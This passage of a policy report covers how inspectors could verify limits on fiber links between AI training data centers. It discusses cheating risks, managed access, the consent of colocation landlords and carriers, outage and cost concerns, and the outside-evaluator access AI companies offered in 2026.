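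To keep foreign instruments off the fiber, the prover could have its own technician run its own OTDR while an inspector chose the strand and watched the screen. But the technician could connect the wrong strand, or the software could display an old trace. The inspector could ask the technician to bend the chosen strand sharply at the panel, which should make a new loss appear on the screen at the panel's distance. The inspector could also bring several reels of fiber of different lengths and choose one to connect in front of the strand. An instrument playing back a recording wouldn't show the reel's length. Software built to cheat might add that length to the recorded trace, so some doubt would remain.

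Supplying equipment in duplicate gives each side a chance to examine it. Suppose the verifier brings *n* identical instruments, and the prover picks one at random for the inspection and takes the others apart. If the verifier has rigged just one, the probability that inspectors use that one is

*P* = 1/*n*

A verifier that rigs one of two instruments has a 50 percent chance of getting it into use, and with ten instruments the chance falls to 10 percent. Rigging more than one would guarantee that the prover examined at least one of them. The calculation assumes that the prover can recognize a hidden change, which is difficult with complex chips. The same method works if the prover supplies the instruments and the verifier chooses.

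The prover would probably want to keep the used instrument as well, in case it had stored data. The verifier would then be unable to check whether anyone had altered it during the visit. The two sides could together seal the instrument and examine it later.

Covers over labels would protect the names of customers and carriers. If a cover hides only the name, inspectors can still read the port number, count the strands and test them with light, but they cannot compare the label with an order or a carrier's letter. The prover could write a code on each cover and keep the matching names on a list in a sealed envelope, and inspectors would check a few entries at random. With 144 covered ports and one false entry, checking ten would give only a 7 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore insist on seeing the name for any strand that leaves the site and fails another check.

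Under START, inspectors who found something ambiguous could ask their escort to photograph it, and each side kept a copy. A more cautious prover could keep the photographs on site by taking them with its own camera and locking the only copies in a safe with one seal from each side. On the next visit, both sides would open the safe, and inspectors would compare the pictures with the panels. Inspectors could take home a hash of each image file to detect any later change.

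Under this arrangement, specialists at headquarters couldn't study the pictures or compare them with permits and satellite images. If the prover ended access, the verifier would also lose its evidence just when it needed it. The register of openings could stay in the same safe, with the same drawbacks. In a Red Zone under the SL5 rules, even the prover's own camera would need an exemption.

Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one government to control a whole inspection. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate recruit from many countries, and states can reject individual IAEA inspectors. With such teams, the verifying state has to trust people it didn't choose, and a prover could use its right of rejection to keep out the few inspectors who know long-distance optics well. INF and START inspectors worked for the other side's government, which gave that government direct evidence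 but also gave it more opportunity to spy.

Inspectors might follow a fixed route, lined with temporary screens, from the gate to the entrance room and the meet-me room. They would see very little of the site, but a prover that knows the route could bring in a cable where they won't see it. Inspectors could therefore confirm the declared fiber but would get almost no evidence that there is no other fiber.

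Random selective access would restore some of that evidence. Suppose a campus has ten server halls and inspectors may choose two at random on each visit, with the racks shrouded but the walls, floor edges and cable openings in view. If an undeclared cable enters one hall, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of choosing that hall on one visit and a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of choosing it at least once in four visits. They would find the cable only if it stays in place and they recognize it. The method suits a chemical plant better, because illegal production is likely to need more space and equipment than one cable. For fiber, inspectors would eventually need to see every hall.

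### The case that rivals would refuse entry

Even if all these arrangements are workable, the United States and China might refuse them at their most advanced sites. States have often kept inspectors away from what they value most. The American version of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities that it decides have direct national security significance. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because, as Harack and colleagues note, effective checks might reveal the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. The thing worth stealing at an AI site is information, so a rival's staff and instruments are harder to accept there than at a missile base.

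Better security might strengthen this objection. Harack and colleagues observe that experts don't believe any civilian AI data center can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A rival that can break in over the network has little need to send a spy with an OTDR. But once a site meets something like the SL5 standard, an inspection could be one of the few ways left to get near the equipment.

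The main evidence against the skeptic is that the Soviet Union let Americans live outside a missile plant fifteen years after rejecting inspections. START later brought inspectors to bases with working long-range missiles. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. AI inspections could likewise begin at older or less sensitive sites. But if an agreement left out the newest sites for several years, it would not cover the sites where joint training mattered most.

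Penalties for refusal would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as both a procedural violation and a presumed breach of the substantive rules. This rule would put pressure on a state that has already promised access, but rivals that will never allow entry won't make that promise.

A prover that won't allow inspectors inside the site might still accept inspections outside the fence. It could route all its declared fiber through a small building at the edge of the property, where inspectors would count strands and measure traffic without seeing the site. Radar surveys and vibration sensors along the fence could help find other cables, but both could miss one. The verifier would get good evidence about the declared links but would have to rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers to learn of a cable that bypassed the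 building.

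## Commercial limits and the access hosts could accept

A government may agree to inspections, but private companies own most of the places inspectors need to see, and those companies have their own customers and contracts. On a single-owner campus, the owner can open nearly everything inside the fence. In a colocation building, an AI developer may control only a locked cage, while other companies own the rest of the fiber's route.

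### Who can consent to what

This table shows who usually owns what in a colocation building, based on general telecom practice. Local law and individual contracts can change this.

| Part of the route | Usual owner | Others who may have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Street manhole and ducts | City or carrier | Road authority, other carriers with cable inside |
| Ducts on the property, entrance room | Landlord | Carriers whose cables run through them |
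| Outside cable and the terminal that lights it | Carrier | Landlord, for entry to the room |
| Meet-me room and cross-connects | Landlord | The carrier or tenant at each end |
| Cage, panel, cords and routers | Tenant | Landlord, for entry to the building |

To trace one fiber strand from the street to a router, inspectors might need the city, a carrier, the landlord and the tenant to provide access on the same day. If each can send an escort on 80 percent of days, and their schedules are unrelated, all four are available on about 41 percent of days (0.8⁴). Short-notice visits would therefore require consent in advance and staff on call.

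The tenant's part of the route is small. Verizon (2019) lists the contents of a private cage in an Equinix building, including one locking door, one demarcation point (where the landlord's cabling meets the tenant's) and a single patch panel for fiber. The tenant could probably bring an inspector that far as a guest, because Equinix, in its terms for US government customers, treats anyone who accompanies a person on the customer's access list as authorized. But the inspector would see only that strands leave the cage, not where they go. Some tenants rent through a reseller, such as the Australian telecom company Vocus (2023), whose consent inspectors may also need.

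An agreement that binds only the AI developer would be easy to evade. Suppose the developer rents one cage, and a company it secretly controls rents another in the same building. The second company orders a long-distance link from a carrier, and a cross-connect joins the two cages. Even if the developer opens everything it rents, inspectors will find only a short cable to a neighboring cage. The evidence of the link is in the landlord's order records and the carrier's contract, but neither the landlord nor the carrier has agreed to show them to inspectors.

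Even an accurate record of a cross-connect may not show whether the fiber stays in the building. Equinix's glossary classes a "campus cross connect", which can run to another of its data centers up to 10 kilometers (6 miles) away, as a kind of standard cross-connect. If a site cap applies to each building, that cable is an inter-site link.

States could close these gaps by passing laws that bind landlords, carriers and resellers as well as AI developers. The United States has already tried putting duties on hosts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2023 executive order required cloud providers to report clusters with both computing capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and more than 100 Gb/s of network bandwidth. The order showed that a government can administer such reporting, but it was revoked in January 2025, before anyone had tested whether the reports would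 be accurate if someone tried to cheat.

### What the contracts would need

Lawyers already advise landlords to put similar duties into leases for a different purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* recommends that companies hosting AI chips require tenants to promise compliance with US law, certify what they use the chips for and accept audits. It also recommends that landlords be able to end the lease after a breach and change its terms if new laws require it. A lease that allows such changes could add a site cap without being renegotiated from scratch.

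For fiber, a lease would need some further terms, which are inferred here from the inspection steps:

- The landlord may show inspectors the orders, port assignments and photographs for every strand that leaves the tenant's space.
- The landlord admits inspectors to the entrance and meet-me rooms within a fixed time, and doesn't warn the tenant.
- The landlord keeps records of cross-connects for several years after their removal.
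- Any subtenant accepts the same terms.

The carrier's contract should name both ends of every circuit and require the carrier to report any change. If the carrier sells wavelength channels instead of whole strands, the contract has to cover the ends of each channel, since channels on the same strand can belong to different customers. Inspectors would also need permission to examine the carrier's terminal, or at least to receive its equipment list.

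A landlord that admits foreign inspectors could violate export-control law. Greenberg Traurig advises hosts to consider who has physical access to the equipment, including government inspectors on site visits. If an inspector works for an organization on a US restricted list, the visit may require prior authorization. A law implementing the agreement would need to exempt accredited inspectors, or a landlord might face penalties for admitting them as the agreement requires.

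### Commercial objections and possible answers

Landlords promise to keep their customers' connections private, and the layout of a meet-me room is often a trade secret too. The general terms that Equinix (2020) used with Transport for London classify "the configuration of cables, networks and services" at its data centers as confidential. The terms allow disclosure without consent when a law, a court or a government body with jurisdiction requires it, but the disclosure must be no broader than necessary. A foreign inspectorate would have no jurisdiction unless domestic law granted it. Even then, the landlord could argue that inspectors need only one tenant's ports.

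If inspectors could see only the declared tenant's ports, they would miss the link through the secretly controlled company. An independent auditor could instead see every name but report only strand totals and discrepancies to the verifier. Covers over unrelated labels, a form of managed access, could serve the same purpose during a visit. The auditor's independence would matter a great deal because the verifier could not check the names itself. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluations of AI companies, would rule out any payment that depends on the findings. A fiber agreement could adopt that rule and let the verifier choose the auditor from an agreed list.

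Outages are a more immediate worry. Operators generally regard human error as one of the main causes of data center outages, and an inspection brings more people and handling into a crowded room. Equinix scripts and schedules its own maintenance, and managers approve it before work starts. In its *SOC 2 Report for Global Data Center Housing Services*, Equinix commits to at least 99.999 percent availability for redundant power, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If a customer expected the same of its fiber, a ten-minute mistake would use up nearly two years of allowed downtime.

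If a technician accidentally disturbs a working link once in every 1,000 strand tests (an assumed rate), testing all 864 strands in the earlier example has a 58 percent chance of causing at least one disturbance (1 − 0.999⁸⁶⁴). Inspectors could reduce the risk by photographing every panel first and handling only the strands that need a light test, such as the 432 that the prover declares internal or spare. They could also work during maintenance windows, when the operator can move traffic to the building's other fiber route. At two minutes a strand, a four-hour nightly window allows 120 tests, so testing the 432 strands would take four nights.

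The prover would know the dates of those windows and could move a hidden connection from an untested strand to a tested one between nights, so inspectors should seal each group of strands as they finish testing it. They would also need to test the other route, since an undeclared connection could be there instead.

Colocation contracts commonly give customers a credit when service fails, so landlords would want to know who pays if an inspector causes an outage. These contracts could treat an approved inspection window as scheduled maintenance, which typically doesn't trigger credits. This would protect the landlord but not the tenant, whose losses at a very large site could exceed $3 million an hour. The states could set up a compensation fund and require inspectors to stop as soon as an alarm shows a fault on a working link.

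Staff time is a smaller expense. Escorting inspectors through a test of all 864 strands would take 58 staff hours, or $14,500 at an assumed rate of $250 an hour. The landlord may care more about losing two trained technicians for most of a week. Under the 2020 Equinix terms, customers pay for the company's time during an audit, and an agreement could likewise require the verifier or the AI developer to pay. Equinix technicians also label and inventory customers' equipment and cables as a paid service, so they could photograph the panels between other jobs.

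Seals on unused ports could also delay upgrades. Suppose a building adds five cross-connects a week and an inspector comes once a month. The operator would use about 22 ports between visits, so inspectors could leave 30 unsealed and list them separately. A camera would need to cover those 30 ports, because a prover could use any of them for a hidden link. If the operator ran out, it could break a seal under the same rules as for an emergency repair. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that verification should aim to reveal tampering instead of making it impossible. This approach suits landlords because no inspector can lock them out of their own equipment.

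### Outsiders whom hosts already admit

Data centers already admit many outside visitors, but few of them count fiber. The table is based on typical industry practice, except for the entry on the customer's auditor, whose rights come from the 2020 Equinix terms.

| Visitor | What the visitor examines | Reach into the meet-me room |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 auditor | Whether the host's controls worked over a period | May test who can enter, but has little reason to count strands |
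| ISO 27001 auditor | How the host manages information security | May sample how it protects cables |
| Customer's auditor | The customer's space, common areas and routine records | Uncertain unless the contract names the room |
| Carrier technician | The carrier's own cable and equipment | Enters, usually with an escort, to work on the carrier's panel |
| Export-control officer | Whether restricted chips are where the buyer said, and who uses them | Usually has no reason to enter |

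SOC 2 is an American auditing standard for companies that handle other companies' data or equipment. The Equinix report covers November 2021 to October 2022. Its auditor tested controls relevant to security and availability and found that they had operated effectively in all material respects, but warned that people can circumvent controls and that conditions can change later. Such a report could give a verifier some confidence in the landlord's visitor logs and door locks, but it would not show where the cables go.

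ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes controls for protecting cables from interception and damage, so an auditor may have reason to look at conduits and panels. But a hidden link can be well protected, and these auditors normally check only a sample, so they are likely to miss a single strand.

A customer's audit rights are closer to an inspection. The 2020 Equinix terms let a customer audit its own space and "the common areas" once in any 12 months, and regulators with jurisdiction over the customer can take part. The audit must take place during business hours on an agreed date, and Equinix can reasonably postpone it. Auditors may review records that Equinix regularly prepares but may not adversely affect other customers. A meet-me room is shared, but landlords often restrict it to their own technicians, so it may not count as a common area. Equinix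 now uses separate country and product terms, and newer contracts may differ.

One audit a year would also be too few. Even if it came at a random time and was certain to expose any link then in place, it would have only a 25 percent chance of catching one that lasted three months. If the date were agreed in advance, the prover could disconnect the link beforehand. The landlord couldn't use traffic data to cover the time between audits, because under the same terms Equinix doesn't monitor cross-connects and leaves network traffic to the customer.

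Carrier technicians are the best precedent for physical access. Landlords already let employees of many competing companies work in the same room, and an escort makes sure they touch only their own equipment. An inspector needs to see more panels than a technician does, but could handle fewer of them.

### What AI companies offered in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The promises concerned model safety, but they give some idea of how much outside scrutiny AI developers will accept.

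Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic would probably treat a map of its fiber the same way.

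OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what the groups may use. It includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. He welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

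Some of the conditions would cause problems in a fiber inspection. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with other employees. But a technician who had spliced a secret cable would be unlikely to report it if inspectors had to involve the company first.

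The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes another proposal, which would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This might protect trade secrets, but the two ends of a fiber link may belong to different companies. Inspectors barred from visiting both would need another way to compare their findings.

Apollo did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and fiber inspectors should want the same right. They could then list in their reports the rooms they couldn't enter and the strands they couldn't test, even if their findings were secret.

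The White House accord of September 29, 2026, also calls for outside auditors. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a voluntary one-page document under which companies would monitor their models, check those controls internally, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord sets no qualifications or methods for the auditor and doesn't require companies to publish the reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. No carrier or colocation landlord did, and neither did Microsoft, which built the Fairwater sites.

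By December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. The controls are partly meant to keep models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor might look at network logs. But nothing in the published descriptions of the accord or the evaluator programs appears to cover cables, meet-me rooms or links between sites. If a company rents its data centers, an evaluator with an employee's access would have no more right than the employee to open the landlord's rooms.

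### Three levels of access

An agreement could still borrow Anthropic's approach of giving different evaluators different levels of access. A host might begin with records and photographs, then allow visits once both sides had settled the rules on confidentiality and outages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud providers already keep billing and operating records on chip use and network bandwidth, although each provider sees only its own part of this activity.

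The judgments in this table are inferences from the contracts, audits and inspection methods described above. No host is known to have agreed to any of these levels for checking a site cap. The labor costs use the assumed rate of $250 an hour, and the photograph estimate allows three minutes for each of 84 pictures.

| Access | What it can prove | Cost to the host | Hosts that might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
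| Records and photographs | Whether orders, port lists and visible cords agreed on a given date, but not where a strand leads | About $1,000 in labor per set of pictures, plus time to gather records and cover names | Most colocation landlords, if the law protects them from confidentiality claims, and most single owners |
| Escorted visits to entrance and meet-me rooms | Whether the strands in known cables are all accounted for, and where the tested ones lead, on the day of the visit | About $14,500 in labor to test an 864-strand cable, plus some outage risk | Large landlords used to audits, and single owners whose fiber rooms are outside their most secure areas |
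| Permanent seals and meters | Whether anyone opened sealed equipment, if the seals work, and the most data that metered links carried | Up to about $900,000 in meter parts at a very large site, plus installation, upkeep and slower upgrades | Owners of new single-tenant training sites, especially if they get a higher cap in return; landlords of shared rooms are less likely to agree |
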